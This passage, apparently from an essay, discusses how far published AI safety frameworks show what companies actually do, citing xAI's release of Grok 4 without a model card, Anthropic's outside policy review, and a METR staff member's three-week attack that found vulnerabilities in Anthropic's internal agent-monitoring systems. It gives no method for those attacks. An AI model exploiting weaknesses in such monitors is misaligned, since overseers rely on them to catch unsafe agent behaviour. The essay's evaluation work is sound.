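A published safety framework is evidence of what a company promised, but the company may do more or less than that. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which had committed to share its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A company might also test carefully but describe its tests badly, and it would then score too low.

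Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed the policy's procedures, but the review doesn't assess whether those procedures made its models safe. Direct inspection is more informative. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and had found several new vulnerabilities, which no score based on the policy's wording could have revealed.

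Documents also can't show what a company would have done without a policy. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous biological requests, but a company worried about lawsuits or bad publicity might have built them anyway. A fairer test would compare companies that adopted frameworks with similar companies that did not, including the Seoul signatories that never published one. Outsiders with the same access to every company would need to assess how well the safeguards work, and the comparison would need to account for differences in money and model capability.
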